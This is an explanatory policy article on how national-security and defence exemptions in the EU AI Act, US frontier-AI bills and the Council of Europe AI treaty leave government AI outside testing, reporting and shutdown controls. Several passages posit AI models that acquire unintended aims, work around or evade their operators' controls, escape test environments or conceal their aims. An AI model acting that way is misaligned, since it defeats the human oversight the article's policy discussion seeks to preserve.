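# National-security exemptions: how governments stay outside the AI controls they impose

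## What it means for a government to exempt itself from AI rules

National-security exemptions are provisions, or gaps in the drafting, that leave military, defence or intelligence activity outside a rule that binds others. They are common in AI regulation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, and reports that such exemptions recur across them. *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (Atlantic Council, 2025) reports that the most wide-ranging and robust frameworks also have them. A government can therefore require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities while its own army uses the same model, or builds a stronger one, without being required to test it.

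A company, a police force and an intelligence agency could all handle the same frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. The company sells access to it, the police use it to search seized phones, and the agency uses it to search intercepted messages. The police and the agency are doing much the same thing. In the European Union, the AI Act covers the police, and it requires the company to run adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) if the model carries systemic risk. It does not cover the agency, because its *Recital 24* places national-security uses outside the law. A country that exempted institutions instead of uses would get a different result, and a body such as the FBI, which does both police and intelligence work, could be only partly exempt.

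### The controls at issue

Under licensing, nobody may train or release an AI model without official approval. The MONITOR Act, one of three frontier AI bills before the US Congress in December 2026, would require approval before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

In a pause, an authority halts the development of more capable AI or caps the computing power used for it. One example is Senator Bernie Sanders's call to ban superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). A milder example is a clause in the SAFE AI Act, another of the three bills, that would let regulators limit how fast a company's models gain capability.

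Enforcing a pause requires knowing who holds the specialised chips that train AI models and what those chips are running. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how states could lose the option of restraint, argues that restrictions become infeasible if states cannot track existing chips, cannot track new ones, or cannot trust their monitoring to withstand subversion.

Shutdown orders let an official halt a model that is already in training or in use. The SAFE AI Act would give the US Commerce Secretary emergency powers of this kind almost immediately, though most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months.

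Testing for dangerous abilities or behaviour, before or after a model's release, is often weak even where no exemption applies. Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification. Six were in binding law, and only two of those applied to the model's developer.

Incident-reporting rules require developers to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill since revised, counts loss of control of a model as a reportable incident even if nobody is harmed. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, developers would have to file a report within 72 hours whenever a model breaks out of its test environment.

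### How a state ends up outside them

A government can escape these controls by several routes, and only some of them involve a clause that exempts anybody.

A purpose-based exclusion depends on what an AI system is used for, regardless of who uses it. Under the EU recital, the Act does not apply to a private contractor that analyses satellite images for an army, but it does apply if the army uses the same software for a civilian purpose.

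An entity-based exclusion depends on who develops or uses the system. Just Security's 2023 article *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations* gives the example of President Biden's executive order on AI and the draft policy that followed it, which in effect left out the security agencies, along with sizeable parts of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. Such an exclusion can cover work far from the battlefield. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, scores travellers by secret algorithm and combs through Americans' social media posts.

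Definitions can also exempt a government without mentioning it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and it applies duties such as publishing a safety framework only to large developers. To count as large, a developer needs more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A state laboratory that trains a model for its own army sells nothing, so it would probably fall below the revenue threshold however much it spent. Revenue tests presumably exist to spare start-ups, and their effect on government projects may be unintended. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, goes further by applying the $50 million minimum to every frontier developer, whereas state laws apply a revenue test only to large ones.

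A waiver lets an agency set aside a rule that otherwise applies to it. For example, an air force that must test its targeting software before using it might be allowed to skip the test in wartime.

In other cases the rule applies, but the agency supervises itself. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, the only US rules on autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive that officials could rescind at any time. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) is addressed to the heads of the departments that use the AI systems, including the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. A footnote states that the framework creates no right that an outsider could enforce against the government in court.

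Finally, secrecy can make a binding rule impossible to enforce. Contracts for government use often require the AI company to keep no data, as Forethought notes, so the company may have no way to learn that a government is breaking its terms of use. The rules themselves may also be secret. Schwab and colleagues left defence out of their survey because states often govern it through unpublished instruments, and a researcher who finds no rule cannot tell whether one exists.

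Some of these routes are much easier to object to than others. Legislators can debate a purpose-based exclusion because it is written into the statute. The effect of a revenue threshold is harder to notice, because readers have to think to ask which developers have no revenue. If the problem is secrecy, rewriting the statute will not help much unless someone with a security clearance also has the power to inspect.

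### The reasons governments give

Governments first appeal to sovereignty, arguing that defence and security are core functions of the state that a general AI regulator should not direct. The EU AI Act bases its exclusion partly on the principle that national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, and adds that public international law is the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The usual objection is that sovereignty determines which government should write the rules, but not whether there should be any. The sovereignty argument is also weaker when private firms do the work. An article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, argues that the EU exception ignores a distinction the EU's Court of Justice has drawn between purely governmental action and activities that involve private parties.

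Secrecy is both a reason for exemption and a means of achieving it. A public incident report could show an adversary where a military system fails. Even confidential oversight carries some risk. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that sharing data with a third party makes it more vulnerable to leaks, and that privacy concerns are especially relevant to government and military work. Critics answer that a programme can be hidden from the public without being hidden from everyone. The Just Security article proposes that security agencies follow the same baseline rules as the rest of the federal government, with narrow and transparent modifications, under an independent body like the one Congress set up after the September 2001 attacks to review counterterrorism programmes. The article also shows that secrecy can protect programmes of unproven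 value as well as capabilities. In 2017 the homeland security department's own inspector general faulted five pilot programmes for monitoring social media because they had not measured whether they worked.

The third reason is the fear of falling behind. Policymakers may resist rules that bind only their own side because they expect to lose strategic advantage. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) note this concern in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, but object that poorly tested weapons undermine the advantage that haste is supposed to bring. A targeting model trained on forest scenes may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and commanders may trust it anyway. Rivals also respond to one another's investments, so when one side speeds up, the other does too. This is a good argument against skipping tests, but a weaker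 answer to a government that fears a pause, since a state that stops alone does give up some advantage. Even Forethought, which wants much stronger rules for government AI, accepts that some of them could slow adoption and considers this a serious drawback.

### Loss of control and misuse

People often confuse two dangers that can follow from an exemption. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, separates them by who is acting: misuse comes from humans who use AI in dangerous ways, while misalignment leads AI systems to act on their own at the expense of human interests.

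Suppose a defence laboratory trains a very capable model and, being exempt, never submits it for outside testing. The model has picked up aims that its developers did not intend, and it works around their controls. The laboratory's staff may all be honest and competent by ordinary standards. But the exemption removed an independent check on the model, and perhaps the duty to warn anyone else once things had gone wrong.

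If a model's operators want to spy on the opposition or stay in office after losing an election, engineering it well enough to do exactly what they say makes matters worse. In Forethought's words, "even a perfectly aligned AI loyally serving a coup-staging principal is catastrophic." Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the people most likely to attempt such a coup, and says it could happen even in an established democracy.

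Governments have always needed soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse orders. Several South Korean commanders did so during a constitutional crisis in 2024. Automation weakens the two things that, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), tie a security apparatus to the people it is drawn from: its members can use their discretion to refuse orders, and they may be unwilling to defend a government that antagonises them.

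It matters which duty an exemption lifts, because different safeguards address different dangers. Outside testing and alignment research address the risk that a laboratory loses control of its model, but they do little about an official who intends to misuse a reliable one. Usage logs that a legislature or a court can inspect might expose an unlawful order, but they would probably miss a model that was concealing its aims. The two dangers can also occur together, since an official who relies on AI systems to seize power has to trust those systems when few people are left who can restrain them.

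### The trustworthy overseer

Every control described above gives somebody power, such as the power to refuse a licence, order a shutdown or see what each chip is doing. People who argue for the controls tend to focus on why companies need supervision and say little about what the supervisor will be like. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to the US Senate, urging it to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. They gave evidence that the companies had released harmful products and had not been fully open about models that escaped control, but none about how the government handles its own models. They argued that tech companies should not set the safety rules for their own products, and it is hard to see why that principle should not apply to a defence ministry that builds or runs the same technology.

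An exemption relies on the unstated assumption that officials are careful and public-spirited. If they are, it does little harm, because they will examine their own models whether or not a law requires it. If they are not, it removes that duty from the people who most need it, while the controls on everyone else continue to increase their relative power. Supporters of tracking have seen this risk for some time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the governance of computing power a double-edged sword that can "prop up the powerful", and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* insists that any plan to monitor chips needs strong protections against abuse by governments. The overseer may also be the kind of body that exemptions usually cover. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes American officials shifting control over AI policy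 from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies.

Some writers distrust governments with powerful AI. *A simple model of AI governance* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) argues that private companies with strong AI are more trustworthy than the government under any administration, but still favors some state control, for fear that the government would otherwise take over the whole industry. *AI pause will likely backfire* objects that the global powers needed to enforce a pause would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Tabarrok cites the history of nuclear technology as a warning, because governments regulated it strictly and cracked down on civilian use while racing one another to build weapons. On this view, rules on private AI would slow the useful applications and leave the military ones alone.

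Readers of that essay pushed back. One replied that how heavily a state regulates companies is a separate decision from how much it spends on military AI. The same reader added that commercial laboratories do much of the basic science, so slowing them also slows military AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI partly over doubts about where regulation was heading, thought a world without rules for AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work) was more dangerous than one with flawed rules. He wanted developers to report their internal capabilities to the public so that nobody could run a secret project. Another commenter argued that anyone who fears that governments will do this work badly should want regulations that bind governments.

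The point about commercial science is probably the most important of these replies, but it holds only while armies depend on commercial laboratories. An exempt state with its own chips and researchers could keep developing AI after companies had stopped. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises a similar problem between countries, where a government might sign an agreement to halt and then develop AI in secret, perhaps with secretly made chips.

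## The EU AI Act's exclusion of military and national-security uses

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI largely as a product. Most of its duties fall on "providers", who develop an AI system and market it or put it into service, and on "deployers", who use one in their work. It bans a short list of practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many that police and border guards use. Article 2(3) excludes military, defence and national-security activity from the Act, and much of the exclusion's scope depends on single words in that clause.

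### The wording of Article 2(3)

The clause begins by excluding "areas outside the scope of Union law" from the Act, according to the text in *Article 2 Scope*, part of the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act. These words add little on their own, since an EU regulation cannot govern matters over which the EU has no power. They also do not specify which matters those are, and governments have argued with the EU's Court of Justice about that for years.

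The same sentence guarantees that the Act will not "in any event" affect Member States' competences (legal powers) over national security. The guarantee echoes Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, the source of the sole-responsibility principle that governments cite. It applies "regardless of the type of entity" a state entrusts with the work, so a ministry can hire a contractor for surveillance without making the work subject to the Act.

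The main exclusion covers AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national-security purposes. "In so far" means the same software can be outside the Act for one use and inside it for another. "Exclusively" narrows the exclusion most, because a supplier that sells one product to both intelligence agencies and police cannot rely on it. The phrase "with or without modification" widens the exclusion, because an agency can buy a civilian product, alter it for security work and still stay outside the Act.

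The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" appears here again, but it does not always benefit the state, because an intelligence agency using AI to screen job applicants is probably covered by the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) confirm that the exclusion depends on a system's purpose. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

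The Act normally applies to foreign providers and deployers if someone uses their system's output in the EU. The final sentence of Article 2(3) exempts them when that output is used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A European army can therefore buy target analysis produced on American servers without making the American supplier answerable under the Act.

### When a system changes its purpose

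Recital 24 addresses AI systems that move between military or national-security uses and uses the Act regulates. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. They guide interpretation but do not create rules.

If an army lends its drone-surveillance software to the police during riots, the software comes within the Act under the recital, however brief the loan, and the police must ensure that it complies. The European Commission adds that they must check this before using it. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, expect that most military systems borrowed this way would count as high-risk and need the EU's CE conformity mark. They ask what guarantees that anyone will bring these systems into compliance, and do not find an answer in the Act.

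*Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) cites Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi, who said that regulators who first see a military system when it enters civilian use cannot fully examine how its makers collected the data or trained the model. Military training data may be classified, or gathered without consent. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disputed that military AI is developed without any governance, pointing to procurement, certification and operating standards that are mandatory in practice. But those standards cover whether a system is suitable for military use. A police force that later adopted the system would have to document other people's design choices, and may not have clearance to read the records it needs.

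Under the recital, dual-use products (those marketed for both security and civilian purposes) fall within the Act, and the provider must make them comply. But an intelligence agency can use such a product, or one intended only for civilians, for national security without being bound by the Act. This exemption matters because some of the Act's strictest rules apply only to use.

### How the exclusion grew

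The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 excluded only AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. Slovenia, which chaired the Council of national governments in the second half of that year, added national security to the exclusion in a compromise text that November. The Council kept the addition in its negotiating position of November 2022.

*National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* (Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou, 2024) suggests that the wording of the AI Act's exclusion most likely comes from a separate dispute over privacy in electronic communications. In February 2021 the Council tried to exclude national-security activity from a draft ePrivacy Regulation "regardless of who is carrying out those activities", whether a public authority or a private operator acting at its request. Governments, above all France's, were unhappy with October 2020 rulings in which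 the Court of Justice had applied EU law to surveillance carried out through private companies.

The military and national-security exclusion reportedly survived fierce negotiations because some governments, led by France, would not give way. The negotiators settled the Act in December 2023 after three days of talks. The Good Lobby, a civil-society group, also describes the late changes as largely French-led. Police forces lobbied separately. Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, a civil-liberties report from April 2025, quotes an internal document crediting the European Clearing Board, an informal group that senior police officers set up, with "important changes" to the Council's position. Those changes concerned how the Act treats police, not the exclusion in Article 2(3).

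Civil-society groups campaigned unsuccessfully against the exclusion. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) published a legal opinion against it in 2022, and disability and digital-rights organisations joined the criticism. They feared that governments would stretch the exclusion to cover ordinary work such as border management. Computer Weekly's *EU's AI Act fails to protect the rule of law* reports that ECNL has since concluded that the finished Act puts industry, security services and police ahead of the rule of law. In EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), the guest contributor Danes je nov dan warns of a grey area between national security and policing.

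Evidence of abuse under the clause itself is hard to find. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* notes that governments often classify such programmes. One of its case studies is France, where a 2015 law gave the intelligence services broad powers to run algorithms over large sets of communications records.

### The conflict with the Court of Justice

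The rulings that had annoyed the governments came on 6 October 2020, in *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*. Courts in Britain, France and Belgium had asked whether a state could make telecoms companies store everyone's traffic and location data, or pass it to the security services. Several governments argued that EU law did not apply because the purpose was national security, but the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. Its *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) explains that a national law requiring telecoms companies to retain or forward such data falls under the EU directive on privacy in electronic communications, even when the aim is to protect national security.

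Even when EU law applied, states could still conduct surveillance. The Court ruled out routine blanket data retention, but a state that faces a serious, genuine threat, present or foreseeable, may still order it for a limited time. A court or an independent body with binding powers must be able to review the order. On the same conditions, the state may run automated analysis over the data of all users, which is close to what an intelligence agency would want an AI system to do.

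The Court also defined national security as a state's interest in protecting its essential functions and society's fundamental interests, which includes preventing and punishing acts that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. A threat to national security must be genuine and at least foreseeable, whereas the general and permanent risk of disorder or serious crime belongs to public security, which EU law governs. The European Commission adopts this definition for the AI Act and notes that the Court has refused to count road safety or the administration of justice as national security.

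The line between national security and public security is difficult to apply to a product. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out that EU law defines the two in much the same terms, including the survival of the population and risks to military interests. They differ almost only in timing, and a company selling software cannot know whether its customer will one day face a foreseeable threat or a general one.

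Vogiatzoglou's main objection is that Article 2(3) exempts private parties along with everyone else, whereas under *La Quadrature du Net* EU law applies once a state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law regulates. The Court's interpretation of the Treaties ranks above an ordinary regulation, so on this argument a future judgment could narrow the exemption. Vogiatzoglou qualifies the point with "arguably".

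Governments answer by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty, arguing that if national security is their sole responsibility, the EU has no right to regulate the tools they use for it. Weaknesses in the Court's reasoning, which Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou set out, somewhat strengthen their case. In 2009 the Court treated the storage of telecoms data as a commercial matter, separate from what the police later did with it. By 2016 it held that storage and police access both came under the privacy directive. It reasoned that because the directive lets states make exceptions for security purposes, a law that uses such an exception must fall within the directive. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou find this reasoning nearly circular, though they welcome the outcome.

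Constantino and van der Linden draw a more modest conclusion from the 2020 judgment: the Treaty did not require the AI Act to exempt national security. This seems right, and it undercuts the claim that legislators had no choice. But it does not show that they were forbidden to include the exemption. The Court was interpreting a directive that provided for security exceptions, and the AI Act is worded differently. The Court could more easily leave the exemption in place and decide for itself what counts as a national-security purpose, so that a government could not avoid the Act merely by labelling an operation "national security".

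Even if Vogiatzoglou's argument succeeded completely, it might cover less AI than it appears to. The Court designed its test for cases where a state orders telecoms companies to help, but an intelligence agency that buys software and runs it on its own computers gives no such order. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou use the example of Pegasus, spyware developed by the Israeli company NSO Group that agencies use to take over phones completely. Some EU governments have admitted buying it. They conclude that its use for national security would fall outside EU law because NSO is not a telecoms provider. They are less sure about data-analysis software like Palantir's. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2023 that its use by police in Hesse and Hamburg was unconstitutional, but EU law might not have applied if an intelligence service had been running it. They propose that the test should depend on whose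 data the state is processing, rather than on which company took part.

### One face-recognition system, four users

A company builds software that picks out faces in live video. Four customers want it.

| User and purpose | Inside the AI Act? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| An army identifies people at a checkpoint in a war zone | No | The laws of war govern the use |
| A counter-terrorism agency gathers intelligence on a suspected plot | No, even if a contractor runs the software | National intelligence law and human-rights law apply |
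| Police look for a suspect through street cameras | Yes | The Act bans this, with exceptions that need independent authorisation |
| A firm resells the software to sports stadiums | Yes | The firm may take on all of a provider's duties |

Under the Act, a distributor becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the product, modifies it substantially, or changes its intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A reseller that sells a battlefield system to stadiums would usually do at least one of these. If the original company had marketed the software to both the army and the police, it would have had to comply with the Act from the beginning.

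The line between intelligence services and the police is much harder to defend. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for purposes that the Act lists, such as finding missing persons and abduction victims, or locating suspects in certain serious crimes. Their country must first pass a law allowing it, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In urgent cases the police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. The list also includes preventing a terrorist attack, which is the Court's own example of national security. Police who search street cameras for a would-be bomber therefore need independent approval under the Act, while an intelligence service searching the same cameras for the same person does not. The exclusion is supposed to depend on purpose, but the purposes here are nearly identical, and in practice the need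 for approval depends on which body orders the search.

Statewatch goes further and argues that even police are exempt from the Act whenever they act for "national security". It cites journalists who fear that governments will use the label to justify AI surveillance of climate protesters. The Commission reads the Act as always covering police who prevent crime or protect public security. A protest would rarely threaten to destabilise a country, so a government that used the label this way should lose in court. But someone would have to sue first, and people seldom know when they are under secret surveillance.

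The Act is lenient to police even where it applies. They register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database, and they need not always tell people that AI contributed to a decision about them. Large EU border and policing databases that go into use before August 2027 have until the end of 2030 to comply. A supervisory authority still oversees the use of these exceptions, whereas an intelligence agency acting for national security has no supervisor under the Act. EU agencies are more constrained than national ones, because the Commission treats the activities of Europol and the border agency Frontex as inside the Act.

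### A frontier model built only for a defence ministry

The national-security exclusion in Article 2(3) covers AI "systems" but does not mention models. The Act treats a general-purpose model as a component on which others can build systems, and gives its developers separate duties. They must document the model, and if it carries systemic risk they must also test it and report serious incidents. Article 2's exclusions for scientific research and for work before release, by contrast, cover "AI systems or AI models".

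The omission probably makes no difference to a ministry that trains its own model. The Act applies to those who place general-purpose models on the EU market, which means supplying them in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. It also applies to organisations that put an AI system into service for their own use, but Article 2(1) contains no such rule for models. A military laboratory that trains a model and keeps it has not placed it on the market, so the Act would not require it to test the model for safety even if Article 2(3) did not exist.

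Recital 97 leaves a little doubt about whether a ministry's own model falls outside the Act. It treats a model as placed on the market when the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A lawyer could argue that a ministry does this when it builds its model into a command system. The likely reply is that the Act excludes the command system, and that a recital cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain.

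It is harder to say whether the Act covers a company that trains a frontier model under an exclusive contract with a defence ministry. This looks like a commercial supply, so the company has arguably placed the model on the market. Read literally, the Act still imposes duties on the company, because Article 2(3) excludes only "systems", while two neighbouring paragraphs refer to "systems or models". Courts usually assume that such differences are deliberate. The opposite reading relies on the guarantee at the start of Article 2(3) that the Act will not "in any event" affect national-security powers. This guarantee applies to the whole Act, including its chapter on models, so it would plainly bar an EU official from demanding the test results of a classified military model.

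The second reading seems more likely to prevail, though the Act's text does not require it. Legal writing is of limited help. Emil Laag, a law student at Gothenburg, found little scholarship on the exemption while writing a master's thesis about it, *Beyond the Scope?*

When a defence ministry subscribes to a frontier model that a company also sells to the public, the ministry's military use is exempt from the AI Act, but the company still owes the usual duties because it has marketed the model. The model will at least have gone through the tests that the Act requires of its developer. A government therefore gets some of the Act's protection indirectly when it relies on commercial models, but not when it builds its own.

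### The law that still applies

Other laws still bind security agencies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its counterpart for police also exclude national security, but the case law of the EU Court of Justice limits those exclusions. Vogiatzoglou argues that EU data protection law, and with it the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, can still apply if an agency's system uses personal data collected by an internet provider or a police force. Scholars disagree about how far the Charter applies when a state invokes national security.

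The European Convention on Human Rights has no general national-security exclusion. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, reviews whether surveillance is proportionate, though it tends to give states more latitude when security is at stake. It has held that governments cannot extend the term "national security" beyond its "natural meaning". The new Council of Europe treaty on AI contains a national-security exclusion, but it does not release its parties from their obligations under the older Convention.

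National law can matter more than either. Constantino and van der Linden describe the 2017 Dutch intelligence law, which requires the secret service to use accurate data and trustworthy algorithmic models. They think these duties may come close to what the AI Act would have required, but they doubt that every Member State has an equivalent law, and they mention states whose intelligence services are accused of questionable practices. Armies are subject to the Geneva Conventions and the rest of international humanitarian law, but Constantino and van der Linden think courts enforce these rules years late, if at all.

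These laws protect people from surveillance, unfair treatment and unlawful attack, but they offer little protection against loss of control over an AI model. Data protection law barely applies to a model that processes no personal data, or only the data of people outside the EU, and human-rights courts generally need a victim before they act. None of the laws described here requires a defence laboratory to find out whether its model can evade its operators' controls, or to warn anybody if it does.

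### The exclusion in 2026

Much of the Act does not yet apply, so for now the difference between exempt and regulated users is smaller than the Act's design suggests. According to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, an agreement in principle of 7 May 2026 moved the high-risk duties for areas such as biometrics, policing and border control from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products, a delay of twelve months.

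The Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since that August. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that no authority had announced any enforcement action a year after the prohibitions took effect. In December 2026, the main difference between a police force and an intelligence agency that use the same face-recognition software is therefore that the prohibitions bind only the police.

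The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 explain its interpretation of Article 2(3) in detail. In May 2026 the Commission also consulted on draft guidelines for deciding which systems are high-risk. In April 2025, Statewatch described a Court of Justice ruling on the conflict with the case law as still to come.

### Would firms build security-only products?

Vogiatzoglou suspects that the exclusion may be more of a power play than a rule with practical effect. Security agencies often lack the money and skill to build their own AI, and useful systems tend to start out in the commercial market. To use the exclusion, a supplier would have to make a non-compliant version for security customers alongside the version that complies with the Act, which may not be profitable. If suppliers sell everyone the compliant version, the agencies will get compliant software whether or not the law requires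 it.

This is partly true, especially for frontier models, which cost far more than a single security customer is likely to pay. But some firms already sell to security customers without a civilian market. Governments in the EU have bought Pegasus, for example. Defence budgets are also rising, and public money can sustain products that the market would not. Besliu describes two projects that the European Defence Fund supports: FaRADAI, an €18 million project on AI for military settings where data is scarce, and EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project to automate the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. Companies in both projects also develop dual-use AI. No EU institution has the authority to track what happens to such systems after the projects end.

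A second version may cost little, because it can be the same software without the paperwork or with a safeguard switched off. The agency can even make these changes itself, since Article 2(3) covers use "with or without modification". Nobody can yet observe how suppliers will behave, because most of them have no high-risk duties to avoid until December 2027.

A larger problem with the argument is that it concerns products, while much of what the Act restricts is conduct. The ban on live face recognition for policing, for example, applies only to use. Even if a camera system has every certificate the Act requires, an intelligence agency can still use it on a crowd without asking a judge. Suppliers' profits don't affect that use, or a ministry that trains a model only for itself.

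## The Council of Europe treaty and national laws with similar exclusions

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law places obligations on governments, whereas the AI Act regulates products. Governments must ensure that AI activities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from a system's design to its retirement, but each chooses its own laws or administrative measures for doing so.

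The treaty binds public bodies more tightly than companies, which is unusual in AI regulation. Public authorities, and firms acting on their behalf, must follow its principles. For other private activity, a government must address the risks but may do so by "other appropriate measures". Babická and Giacomin's *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* cites media reports that the United States, Britain, Japan and Israel pressed to leave the private sector out altogether. Despite the stricter rules for public bodies, an intelligence service or an army may have no duties under the treaty.

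### Security, research and defence

Article 3 of the treaty contains three exclusions of very different strength, for national security, research and development, and national defence.

According to the treaty's Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024), a state "is not required to apply" the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests. A government could choose to apply it to its intelligence services anyway. Exempt activities must still comply with international law and respect the country's democratic institutions and processes. Any that interfere with human rights must also have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate, as far as the state's other treaties require.

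Most of these conditions restate duties that governments already had. Security services are exempt from the requirements that the new treaty adds, such as managing an AI system's risks and impacts, offering remedies to people the system affects and answering to an oversight body. A security service that used AI against the political opposition would breach the condition about democratic institutions, but the treaty sets up no court to hear such a complaint.

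The treaty's national-security exclusion is based on an activity's purpose and extends to contractors. An activity need only relate to national security to be excluded, which is a looser test than the AI Act's "exclusively". The treaty still applies to dual-use systems to the extent that their intended uses are unrelated to national security. It applies to ordinary policing only while national security is not at stake, so a police counter-terrorism unit could fall outside the treaty. Under the European Commission's reading, the AI Act would still apply to that unit.

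The exclusion for research and development benefits companies as much as governments. The treaty does not apply to work on AI systems that nobody can yet use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Two provisions still apply to research, one on "safe innovation" and one on governments sharing information about risks. The drafters also intended that once somebody makes a system available, its design and development should comply with the treaty.

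Babická and Giacomin object that this allows developers to build systems that violate human rights by default, since nobody checks the systems at the start. They add that the treaty contains no method for identifying potentially harmful research activities. This matters for loss of control because a model may first evade its operators during development. A government could reasonably argue either that testing such a model falls under the treaty or that it does not.

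The treaty excludes "matters relating to national defence" without conditions. The drafters took this phrase from the Council of Europe's founding statute. The Explanatory Report notes only that other international law still covers military AI.

Suppose a company, an intelligence agency and an army each train a frontier model, and each runs a test in which the model might break into outside computers. The treaty may apply to the company's test because of the risk to other people. It applies to the intelligence agency's test only if the government chooses not to use the security exclusion, and it never applies to the army's test. A government whose signals-intelligence agency serves both the military and the intelligence services would therefore have a reason to describe the agency's work as defence, and the treaty does not define the boundary between defence and national security.

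### How the exclusions got into the treaty

Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, including the United States, Israel, Japan and Canada, took part in the negotiations as observers, along with the EU. So did 68 representatives of civil society and industry. An early draft explicitly covered the design and development of AI systems, and the exclusion for research came later.

On defence, the drafters rejected numerous recommendations from civil-society groups and human-rights bodies. According to Babická and Giacomin, the European Commission had lobbied on the other side for an explicit exclusion for AI systems developed exclusively for national security and defence, to match the AI Act. The final text went further, since neither the security exclusion nor the defence exclusion contains the word "exclusively".

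The founding statute did not require this outcome. It keeps defence outside the Council of Europe's remit, which makes sense for military budgets, alliances and the conduct of operations. But it also makes the Council responsible for human rights, democratic institutions and the rule of law, and Babická and Giacomin point out that these values apply in wartime too. They also note that military technology often gains civilian uses later, which raises the same problem as under the AI Act.

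### The comparison with the European Convention on Human Rights

Critics also compare the treaty with the Council of Europe's own European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which has no blanket exclusion for security. The convention lets governments restrict certain rights, including privacy and free expression, for national security, but they must show that the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society. Even in war, a government that wants to suspend particular rights must formally derogate from them under Article 15, a requirement that would be pointless if the convention did not apply to defence.

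The European Court of Human Rights has applied this test to large-scale surveillance. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. United Kingdom* (2021), it accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk, but held that Britain's earlier system violated the rights to privacy and free expression, partly because no independent body authorised the warrants. Babická and Giacomin concede that the Court has been inconsistent about how much latitude to give governments on security.

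The criticism of the AI treaty's exemptions is sound, but the exemptions have a limited effect. The 1950 European Convention on Human Rights still binds intelligence services and armies, so they avoid only new duties that would have applied before any harm occurred. Losing those duties still matters, because human-rights courts generally act only afterwards.

### A treaty not yet in force

The Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* on 23 October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and the EU. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. Five signatories must ratify the treaty before it takes effect, including three members of the Council of Europe, Eunews reported when the treaty opened for signature. The EU is not a member. The treaty takes effect at least three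 months after the fifth ratification, so it could not enter into force before February 2027 even if four more signatories had ratified in the last week of October.

No EU country has signed the treaty in its own name. The EU ratified it for matters within its own powers, which do not include national security. It also declared that it will apply the treaty to private actors through the AI Act, so the exclusion in Article 2(3) of the Act applies too. The treaty would probably change nothing for a French or German intelligence service, even without the security exclusion.

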